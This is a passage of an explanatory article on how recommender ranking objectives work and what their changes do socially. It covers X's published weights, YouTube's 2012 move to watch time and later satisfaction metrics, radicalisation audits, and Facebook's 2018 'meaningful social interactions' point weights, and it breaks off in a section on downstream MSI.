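# Step changes in recommender ranking objectives and their social effects

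## What is a ranking objective, and what counts as a step change in one?

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large collection and puts them in order for a particular person. YouTube's home page, the feeds of Facebook and Instagram, and the "For You" timeline on X (formerly Twitter) all use one. Engineers choose a quantity, called the ranking objective, that the system can estimate for every post and every user, such as how many minutes of a video the user will probably watch. The system then puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top.

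Companies revise their ranking objectives, and the dates of some revisions are public. YouTube moved from views to watch time in 2012, and in 2018 Facebook adopted a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Whether such changes altered the news people read or how they feel about their political opponents is disputed, partly because "the algorithm changed" can mean several different things.

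### How a feed gets its order

X is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the probability that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results to get the post's score. It then adjusts some scores. For example, under the code's default settings, it multiplies the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow by 0.5625. Finally, it applies more filters and inserts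 the advertisements.

The core of this is one line of arithmetic:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a ranking weight, the number of points the formula gives to that action. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta, gives the same formula for Instagram. Some predictions there are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, instead of probabilities.

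The two halves of the formula differ in kind, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out. A prediction is a forecast, and it can be right or wrong. A weight is a judgement by the company about how much one reaction is worth against another. In 2023 X's formula gave 13.5 points to a reply, 1 to a repost and 0.5 to a like, so that one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Two invented posts show what a cut of that size can do if the other two weights stay where they were:

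| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.233 | 0.105 |

Changing the weight moves post A ahead of post B, even though the forecasts stay the same. The order depends only on the ratios between weights, so doubling every weight would not affect it.

A company can also change the objective without touching an existing weight, by adding a new action to the sum or combining the predictions differently, and the effect may be large. Li and Gao simulated X's ranking using posts about the 2024 US election and compared how much exposure low- and high-credibility sources received. Changing the weights did not narrow the gap, but marking down posts that the model expected to get few replies or quotations did. A simulation cannot show how real users would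 have reacted, but this one does show that the objective depends on more than its weights.

### The score, the goal and the thing people want

Companies usually rank a feed by one number and judge the team that runs it by another. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, separates four levels at which a platform may "maximise" something. The first is company-wide figures such as revenue or daily active users. The second is a team's targets over six to twelve months, and the third is the measurements from one or two weeks of testing that decide whether a feature launches. These three levels are all goal metrics. The fourth level is the terms of the ranking formula.

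Instagram's formula adds up predictions about likes, shares, comments and viewing time, and an automated search adjusts the weights to raise a few main metrics. For most of the terms that Chen and colleagues tested, the main metric was sessions, meaning separate visits to the app. The choice of metric determines which formula the engineers keep. In one experiment, they tested two versions of predicted viewing time. The plain prediction raised time spent by about 0.2% and slightly lowered the number of posts that people saw. The other version, which gave most credit to posts expected to exceed their own average viewing time, raised time spent by almost exactly as much, but it also raised the number of posts seen by 0.77% and moved the feed towards photos and shorter items. A team that measured only time spent would have had little reason to prefer either version.

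A like, a minute watched or a return visit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a target that users and societies care about but no server can log directly, such as whether the evening was well spent or whether people came away better informed. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. In ranking, this can happen in two ways. First, suppose that a post's predicted engagement equals its real value to the user plus some error. Sorting by predicted engagement favours posts with large positive errors as well as posts with high value, so predicted engagement overstates the value of the top posts even if nobody is trying to game the ranking. Second, people who post learn what the ranking rewards and supply more of it, including things that raise the proxy and do nothing for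 the target. Proxy pressure is the strength of this reward for raising the proxy, whatever happens to the target.

How far a proxy diverges from its target varies from one proxy to another and has to be measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 in which users rated the posts with the very highest reach "bad for the world" more often than the average post, and "good for the world" less often. This is a correlation, which ranking may not have caused. The 2023 paper *Choosing the Right Weights* sets each weight by how faithfully a behaviour reflects value to the user and how noisy the system's prediction of that behaviour is. A behaviour that strongly indicates value may therefore deserve only a modest weight if the system predicts it poorly. Asking users directly helps only in part, because a platform must still predict the answers for all the posts it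 didn't ask about. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at around 0.2.

### Five things that change at different speeds

At least five things can change in a recommender system and the society that uses it: the weights in the ranking objective, the accuracy of the predictions, what users see, what producers post, and social outcomes such as hostility between political parties.

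Platforms can change the weights in a ranking formula quickly and often. Adding a term to Instagram's formula is a configuration change that ships in hours and that engineers can reverse just as fast, according to Chen and colleagues. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that Twitter kept its weights in a separate file because it adjusted them so often. He was writing soon after the release, and the company had already updated the published version once.

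Predictions improve gradually as models learn from more behaviour, or all at once when a company replaces the model. X replaced its model in its January 2026 release but kept the weighted sum. If a model gets better at finding posts that earn points under the same formula, proxy pressure rises with no change in the objective, and there may be no announcement from which to date the increase.

Users see a different feed as soon as they reload it, but the feed doesn't change in proportion to the change in score. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, since reach results from a feedback loop between users and the ranking and may rise by less or more than the score.

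Producers have to notice a ranking change before they can respond to it. The manager of a news page sees some posts do better than others, tries a different format and keeps what works, and other pages copy it. This supply response plausibly takes weeks or months. Social outcomes are further removed from the ranking change and have many causes besides feeds. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They caution against concluding that platforms have no effect on these outcomes, partly because experiments on individual users don't capture how publishers respond.

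### Step, ramp and kink

Suppose we plot one of these five things week by week, and a company releases a new formula at time T. A step is a jump to a new level that lasts. A ramp is a climb over some period that then settles at the new level. A kink is a change of slope without a jump, as when a line that was rising slowly before T rises faster afterwards. A pulse is a jump that soon disappears.

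Statisticians do not always use the words this way. A guide for evaluating health policies, *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, gives the name "ramp" to the change of slope. Its two variables are useful under any name. S is 0 before T and 1 from then on. R is 0 before T and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. In their simplest use they enter an equation for the outcome y at time t:

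y = a + b·t + c·S + d·R + error

Here c measures the step and d measures the kink. A ramp that settles at a new level is a kink followed by an opposite kink, so it looks the same as a lasting change of slope if the series ends before the second kink.

The word "step" can describe a change in any of the five things, and a fair amount of loose argument comes from switching between them. A release date is evidence of a step in the weights, but not of a step in what people saw, and even less of one in what newspapers published or how voters felt. Each of those needs its own data series. The shape of the change can also differ from one series to the next. A sudden change in the weights might produce a sudden change in exposure, then a gradual change in supply as publishers catch on, and either a change in the trend of hostility or no change in hostility at all.

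Even the weights themselves can change less abruptly than an announcement suggests. Bekavac and Mayer note that settings in X's code can differ between experiment groups, so two people's feeds may use different weights on the same day. If a company extends a new formula to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, each user experiences a step change, but the average weights across all users change more gradually.

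A step change in a ranking objective is a sudden change in what earns points, and it is large compared with routine tuning. Improving the prediction model doesn't count, even if it alters the feed a lot. There is no agreed threshold for how large the change must be. Cutting the reply weight by more than half looks like a step change under most interpretations, while adding an Instagram term that raises sessions by a few hundredths of a percent looks like tuning.

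### What the studies need in order to show cause

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old ranking or the new one and compares the two groups. It is the strongest design available because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect. It needs a great many users to detect small effects. In the Instagram experiments, each group received 3% of traffic, and the effects on sessions were below 0.1%. Testing many outcomes also risks false positives. Chen and colleagues had 270 comparisons, of which about 14 would have looked significant by chance, so they fixed in advance which outcomes would count for each change. The test also assumes that one user's ranking does not affect another user's results, which is doubtful on a social network. If the new ranking leads people to comment more, their friends in the other group receive the comments.

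A holdout is a group that a company keeps on the old ranking after everyone else has moved. It needs the same random assignment, but it can run for months or years, and a result may reverse over that time. Facebook once gave a random group of users a formula with fewer terms for the quality of posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that those users were more active after one month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. A holdout cannot isolate the supply response, because publishers write for the ranking that most of their readers have. The held-out users see the same changed posts as everyone else, so that part of the effect cancels out of the comparison.

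Researchers who study the behaviour of producers or whole countries mostly have to work without random assignment. An interrupted time series tracks one outcome before and after a known date to look for a step or a kink. According to *Assessing the efficacy of cash incentive policies in enhancing remittance inflows*, the change must reach the entire population at a single point in time. A staged release does not meet this condition. The design also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change, as *The impact of policy interventions to promote the uptake of biosimilar medicines* states explicitly. No data can confirm this, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

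Choosing how long to measure before and after a change is also difficult. *Obesity-Related Discourse on Facebook and Instagram Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic* used 14 days on either side of each event, on the grounds that a shorter period might miss part of the effect and a longer one might include some other event. Two weeks is reasonable for a burst of posts but probably too short for a newsroom to change its habits. A year-long window will also include elections, scandals and further changes to the ranking.

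Difference-in-differences deals with some of this by adding a comparison group. The researcher takes the change over time in the group that the new ranking affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it did not. This removes the effect of anything that moves both groups equally, such as an election. For example, a study could compare news outlets' posts on Facebook with the same outlets' posts on Twitter, before and after Facebook changed its formula. The result is causal only if the two series would have moved in parallel without the change. Similar trends beforehand make this more believable but do not prove it. The new ranking must also not affect the comparison group. If an outlet rewrites its headlines to suit Facebook and then uses the same headlines on Twitter, both series move, and the subtraction will understate the effect of the ranking change.

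## What did YouTube change when it replaced views with watch time?

In March 2012 YouTube switched from ranking its suggested videos mainly by clicks to ranking them mainly by how long people watched. The change is unusually well documented because the company announced it, gave its reasons and later described what happened to its traffic. But nearly all of that evidence comes from YouTube itself, and it concerns clicks and viewing time. The main studies of politics on YouTube came years later, after the company had changed the objective again.

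### The click-maximising system of 2011

Cristos Goodrow, an engineer, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. As he recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), his team put views above everything else and trained a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but users were moving from video to video without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another video, and another, and the system counted every click as a success.

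In August 2011, YouTube released a change to suggested videos that favoured those with high "engagement", which it measured primarily by click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Time spent watching was a secondary factor. The blog post *sex up your thumbnail increase youtube views* reproduces a message in which a YouTube employee called the release the most significant change to suggested videos in some time and explained to video makers why some of them had lost traffic.

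In September 2011, Goodrow argued for a different goal in an email to YouTube's leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email from a book by the investor John Doerr.

### The switch of March 2012

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, posted on the company's UK blog on 12 March 2012, compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. YouTube said it would now give priority to time watched but would still consider clicks. The release therefore reversed the priority of two signals that were already in use. "Replaced views with watch time" is a fair summary of the goal but overstates the change in the inputs.

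Goodrow dates the switch to 15 March. YouTube also gave March as the date of the change to suggested videos when it announced in October that it was starting to adjust search in the same way. Some accounts put the switch in August, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* seems to, because YouTube published a fuller explanation that month. The August post describes changes that YouTube had already made over the previous few months.

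YouTube had warned that videos that didn't keep people watching would lose views "over time", but total daily views fell by about 20% in a single day. User behaviour changed abruptly along with the formula, as one would expect when a system stops rewarding clicks for their own sake. According to Business Insider, Goodrow was alarmed until he saw from the figures that as many people as before were visiting and that watch time was rising.

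The rise in watch time is harder to measure from outside. In August YouTube wrote that viewing time across the site had increased immediately and kept rising as engineers made further adjustments, but it gave no figures. This suggests an initial jump followed by faster growth than before. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reported that average watch time reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. That period also includes the August 2011 release, so the March switch can't account for all of the increase.

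In its August post, YouTube also said it wanted to suggest videos that increased a person's total viewing time, including the next video and the ones after it, rather than maximise the length of a video or the time spent on it. Suppose one viewer watches six minutes of a ten-minute video and then leaves the site, while another finishes a three-minute video and then watches twelve minutes of other videos. By this standard the short video did better, because the second viewer watched for fifteen minutes in total and the first for six.

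### Expected watch time as a training target

YouTube did not publish the model it used in 2012. The best technical description of the watch-time era is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). In the system it describes, one neural network picked candidate videos from the whole collection and a second ranked them. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary on a computer-science blog, quotes the paper's goal for the second network, which was to predict expected watch time from past occasions when the site had shown someone a video, whether or not they clicked.

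Expected watch time here means minutes watched per showing, with zero for everyone who didn't click. It is the probability of a click multiplied by the average viewing time after one. An invented example based on Goodrow's fight videos shows how it differs from counting clicks:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Average viewing after a click | Viewing per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight | 1,000 | 30 | 0.5 minutes | 0.015 minutes |
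| Footage of the fight | 1,000 | 10 | 5 minutes | 0.050 minutes |

Ranking by expected clicks favours the first video by three to one, but ranking by expected watch time favours the second by more than three to one. The title and thumbnail still matter, because a video that nobody clicks on gets no watch time.

The engineers built this into the training with a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. Normally every example counts once. YouTube counted each clicked example in proportion to the time the person watched, and each unclicked example once. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) works out why this gives the desired quantity. If the site shows videos N times, people click k times, and Tᵢ is the viewing time after click i, the odds that the model learns are

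odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = E(T) / (1 − p)

where E(T) is expected watch time per showing and p = k/N is the click-through rate. With p at around 0.01 the denominator is almost 1, so the odds are nearly equal to expected watch time. For the fight footage they are 50/990, or 0.0505, against a true value of 0.050.

This target is narrower than the aim YouTube had announced, because it credits a video with the minutes people spend on it and ignores whatever they watch next. The wider aim could still influence which model engineers chose, since they judged models by the watch time observed in live A/B tests, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). The target also has a known weakness, which is the main subject of the 2022 paper. People tend to spend more minutes on long videos simply because they are long, so a model trained on minutes may favour length.

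### A billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube also adopted a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Doerr, who describes the goal in his book, told the stock-exchange operator ICE that this was about 20% of the world's television viewing. In August 2012 people were watching a little over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, or roughly 130 million a day. MediaPost's *how youtubes big goal backfired* reports that the company was a third of the way to its goal by 2014, and Goodrow announced in *You know what’s cool?* that it had reached it in 2016.

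According to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarises Doerr's account, the team made about 150 small changes during 2016, each affecting watch time by about 0.2%, and reached the goal in October. If every change added the full 0.2% and the gains multiplied, they would have raised watch time by about 35%. The March 2012 release was the dramatic change, but most of the growth in viewing came later, and much of the engineering behind that growth was incremental. These figures can't separate the effect of better ranking from the effects of the spread of smartphones and the larger supply of videos.

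During these years, watch time was the quantity the model predicted, the measure that decided A/B tests and the company's headline goal. This created strong pressure to increase minutes watched, a proxy measure.

### How creators responded

Some creators felt the change at once. Goodrow remembered calls from creators who thought the site had broken, including one who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading and who could no longer pay his mortgage. By August, five months after the change, YouTube had heard from creators who were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and from others who were lengthening theirs to collect more watch time. YouTube advised against both.

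YouTube and marketing agencies helped creators work out what the ranking rewarded. The week after the announcement, YouTube's *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012) gave partners (creators in its revenue-sharing programme) estimates of watch time for each video and channel. On 19 March, Bounteous' *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012) told clients that the system counted total seconds watched, not the percentage of a video that people completed, which was a reason to make longer videos.

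People in the industry commonly say that videos then got longer and that gaming channels and frequent uploaders did well, but they are relying on memory, without counts of video lengths or uploads before and after March 2012. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) gives one such account, in which gamers such as PewDiePie got ahead but media companies that could produce a long video every day gained most. The account is plausible, since someone playing a game can fill an hour far more cheaply than an animator can.

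Even with such counts, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the ranking change. Longer viewing also gave YouTube more chances to insert advertisements, so creators had a reason to make long videos regardless of the ranking. YouTube's creator blog archive for October 2012 also lists new watch-time reports on the 11th, the search change on the 12th and an announcement about monetisation settings on the 18th (YouTube, 2012). A researcher who found longer videos that November could not tell which of the three was responsible.

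YouTube now disputes the belief that creators must upload often to keep their views. On a help page as it stood in April 2026, it reports that it studied thousands of channels that took a break and found no correlation between the length of the break and the change in views. This finding concerns the present system, and it doesn't show that breaks are harmless, because channels with loyal audiences may be the ones that take long breaks.

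### From watch time to satisfaction

*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube replied that it had adopted watch time to reduce clickbait. Both can be right, because watch time can penalise misleading thumbnails without penalising gripping conspiracy theories.

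YouTube moved away from pure watch time in stages. In 2015 it began demoting sensational tabloid videos on the home page. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that demoting such content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on it. If so, the earlier ranking had not been maximising watch time over a period that long. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that in 2016 YouTube changed the recommendation algorithm to "focus on satisfaction", using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

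YouTube uses the surveys to measure what Goodrow calls "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. A model predicts the missing ratings, and the company keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. By 2019 the ranking system had several objectives. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings.

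Satisfaction is also a proxy, and it fails when viewers like extremist or false videos. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that extremist channels please the people who watch them. Recent videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Goodrow acknowledged in 2021 that a viewer may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it.

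YouTube responded by adding a second set of rules that can overrule the engagement and satisfaction scores. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its content rules without doing so. Human evaluators rate samples, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. The company reports that this cut watch time on borderline videos by 70% in the United States that year. That figure covers only videos that its own classifier labelled borderline and that it had recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. By 2021 Goodrow put recommended borderline videos at well below 1% of consumption, with a target of under 0.5% of views.

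Bergen and Shaw also learned of two new internal goal metrics. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time, but people familiar with the plans said both metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators.

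A later paper by Google engineers shows how far the machinery had moved from a fixed formula. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, described a system that learns how to combine the predictions about a user's behaviour, where the previous one used a formula that engineers tuned. It retrains continuously, and its main reward is "user satisfaction on watches". It orders videos by

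score = [p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × lift

The fraction is the chance that a person looking at a suggestion clicks on it, given that they either click or abandon the list. Lift is the predicted future satisfaction if they click, minus the predicted future satisfaction if they abandon the list. Abandoning the list has some value because people who leave one page of YouTube often carry on watching from another. When the engineers set that value to zero, satisfaction from the suggestions beside a video rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. Like the 2012 system, this one values a suggestion by the viewing that follows, but it measures satisfaction instead of minutes. In live tests, the first version raised the satisfaction metric by 0.21%, and a later refinement added 0.66%.

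On a help page in early 2026, YouTube described the algorithm's goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising long-term viewer satisfaction. Watch time is still an input. The company tells creators that the share of a video people watch matters more for short videos, and the number of minutes watched matters more for long ones. YouTube doesn't announce every revision. Tubefilter reported that in September 2025 dozens of channels saw views of their older Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, drop suddenly while views of newer ones held steady. Creators inferred from their own charts that the ranking had changed, but the company had not confirmed a change.

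### Do recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

The best-known charge against YouTube is that its recommendations lead people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. The audits below can show how the later system behaved, but none of them measures the effect of the 2012 switch. Most collected their data after 2019, when the system had different objectives and YouTube was demoting borderline videos.

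Researchers have mostly used panel studies, which track what real people watch but not what YouTube offered them, and audits, in which automated accounts follow the recommendations. Audits don't show what a real person would have watched otherwise. The two methods tend to produce conflicting results. In an audit run in 2021 and 2022, UC Davis researchers found that right-leaning accounts were more likely than left-leaning ones to receive suggestions from channels that spread extremism or conspiracy theories. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises a panel study that found little sign of a radicalisation pipeline.

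Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots with fresh accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top suggestion, one a random suggestion from the sidebar and one a random suggestion from the home page.

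The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90.

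This is good evidence that the 2023 system did not, on average, push people further than they would have gone on their own. It is weaker evidence about where their tastes came from. The design treats whatever a person watched next as their preference, but that person may already have spent years clicking on YouTube's suggestions. Like a holdout, the comparison also doesn't measure how the ranking affected what creators made. The study limits its conclusions to the period after 2019 because nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system to test it.

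Newer audits have mostly found that YouTube recommends more of the same rather than steadily more extreme videos. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found mild ideological echo chambers that came mainly from users' own choices. It also found "content rabbit holes", in which the algorithm kept recommending videos similar to the current one, but no path towards increasingly extreme material.

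*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examined chains of five recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Far-left and far-right videos made up the vast majority of politically labelled recommendations, starting from the first step. Accounts also had a strong tendency to get more of whichever political side they had watched, and this tendency was strongest for left-wing, centrist and neutral videos. So a system can recommend a lot of extreme content without leading users to it gradually. How much it recommends may depend on the country and on who makes political videos there.

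None of these audits accounts for all the personal data Google can use. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that Google can also personalise recommendations using people's browsing on other websites, while earlier audits of political bias had considered only activity on YouTube. A new account that has watched 60 videos therefore lacks much of the data that can shape a real person's recommendations.

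There is less evidence on what the videos do to viewers. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in 2021 and again in 2022 and obtained their viewing histories for the year between. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for their views with 286 whose willingness had not changed. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the second. The channels the first group particularly favoured produced 39.8% more angry language than the channels it didn't.

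The researchers then tested whether angrier videos came before or after angrier viewing. For the group that had become more extreme, each helped to predict the other about three days later, which fits a feedback loop between creators and their audience. Six of 24 such tests were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. But the statistics are fragile, because for each test the researchers reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, which makes false positives more likely. Viewing histories also don't show whether people found a video through a recommendation, a search or a subscription.

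*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested whether slanted recommendations change political attitudes. The researchers built two versions of a YouTube-like site from real videos and real recommendation links. After each video, one version offered four more that mostly shared its political slant, and the other offered two from each side. Which version participants used had little effect on their political attitudes. However, they watched at most five videos in one sitting, while the concern about YouTube is its effect over years.

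## What did Facebook change when it adopted "meaningful social interactions"?

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour comments, reactions and reshares, partly at the expense of time spent, which YouTube's 2012 change had favoured over clicks. Outsiders know more about how Facebook's change worked than YouTube's, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organisations published extracts in 2021. The documents include ranking weights, an unpublicised business reason for the change, and some of what Facebook's staff measured afterwards.

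### The announcement and the motive behind it

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Its News Feed, the main list of posts that users see, already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and rank those posts higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over public content.

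Space in the feed is limited, so Facebook had to show less public content. Mosseri warned that Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians, might see their reach, video viewing and referral traffic fall. Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments would lose the most, and Pages that got friends talking to each other would lose less. He noted that live video drew six times as many interactions on average as ordinary video. Even in the announcement, he thus treated the number of interactions as a sign of how meaningful they were, although Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

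Refinery29 (2018) reported that the new ranking would roll out over weeks, as part of a larger shift over several months. Facebook was also working on how it ranked news. *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, a set of unsigned notes from a session for publishers, lists trusted sources, informative content and local news as Facebook's priorities for the year. A change in news traffic in early 2018 could therefore have several causes.

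Facebook said the change was meant to improve well-being. *Hard Questions* (2017), a company post from the month before, reviewed research on social media and stressed that health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of people's relationships. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the documents, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He cited research finding that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to go down.

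Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to internal memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people share something from their own lives, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The change was based partly on a guess about the cause of these declines. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect video and other professional content.

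The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the motives call for different measures of success. Facebook would have to ask people to find out whether they are better off, while it could detect a fall in comments with a count, which is the kind of metric it adopted.

### Setting the weights in little more than a month

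Facebook decided in November 2017 to judge the News Feed by meaningful interactions and had a first formula by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report by Metz, describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 about how Facebook could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month".

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw this as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write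 in response to each kind of feedback.

The survey measured what people value, while the experiments measured what gets them to post again, which was the problem Facebook faced in 2017. A comment could therefore get a high weight only because it led people to post again. Metz does not say how much the survey and the experiments each contributed to the final weights, but she concludes that the process involved trial and error and human judgement as well as statistics.

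Jenna Burrell, of the research non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. This gap carried over into the formula, which scored a long, furious comment as highly as a long, kind one. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of research had led to the metric, and that the company had tested it three times before launch, at various strengths, on a subset of users.

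### The points

The December note gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares also qualified if they included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

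Press accounts differ on the weight given to event replies. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Metz's figure is safer for the launch because it comes from a dated note in which these weights are described as final for that half-year. Hagey and Horwitz don't date their list, which may come from another version of the formula. The two accounts agree on every other item in the table that both cover.

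Facebook used the points as a goal metric, by adding up actual interactions, and to guide ranking, by predicting the interactions a post would cause. Two invented posts illustrate the effect on a feed: post A is pleasant and gets likes, and post B gets people talking.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score at 1 point per comment | Score at 30 points per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.25 |
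| Post B | 4% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.64 |

If a comment is worth w points, A scores 0.10 + 0.005w and B scores 0.04 + 0.02w. The scores are equal at w = 4, and B scores higher for any larger w. Facebook used 30, far above that threshold. At 30 points, comments supply 94% of B's score and 60% of A's, even though A is 20 times as likely to get a like as a comment.

The multipliers can reverse the order again. Suppose A's interactions come from friends and count in full. If B's come from members of the same group, B still leads, by 0.32 to 0.25. If they come from strangers, B drops to 0.19 and ranks below A. In this respect the formula did reflect what people had said in the survey, because it counted a discussion among friends for much more than the same discussion among strangers.

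Real scores had many more terms than this. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on the same leak, put the average post's score at a few hundred and noted that Facebook has said its predictions can use more than 10,000 signals.

The spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had considered likes, comments and shares before. She was right that the inputs were already in use, as YouTube's were in 2012, but she left out the weights. It is uncertain how much the weights rose in January 2018, because the press accounts don't give a full set of earlier ones. Merrill and Oremus date the fivefold weight on reactions to 2017, so at least one part of the formula may have been in use before the announcement.

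### Downstream MSI

The points above cover what happens between a post and the person looking at it. Facebook also gave a post credit for the interactions it expected after that person reshared it, which it called downstream MSI. In its simplest form this is

downstream MSI = P(reshare) × expected points after the reshare

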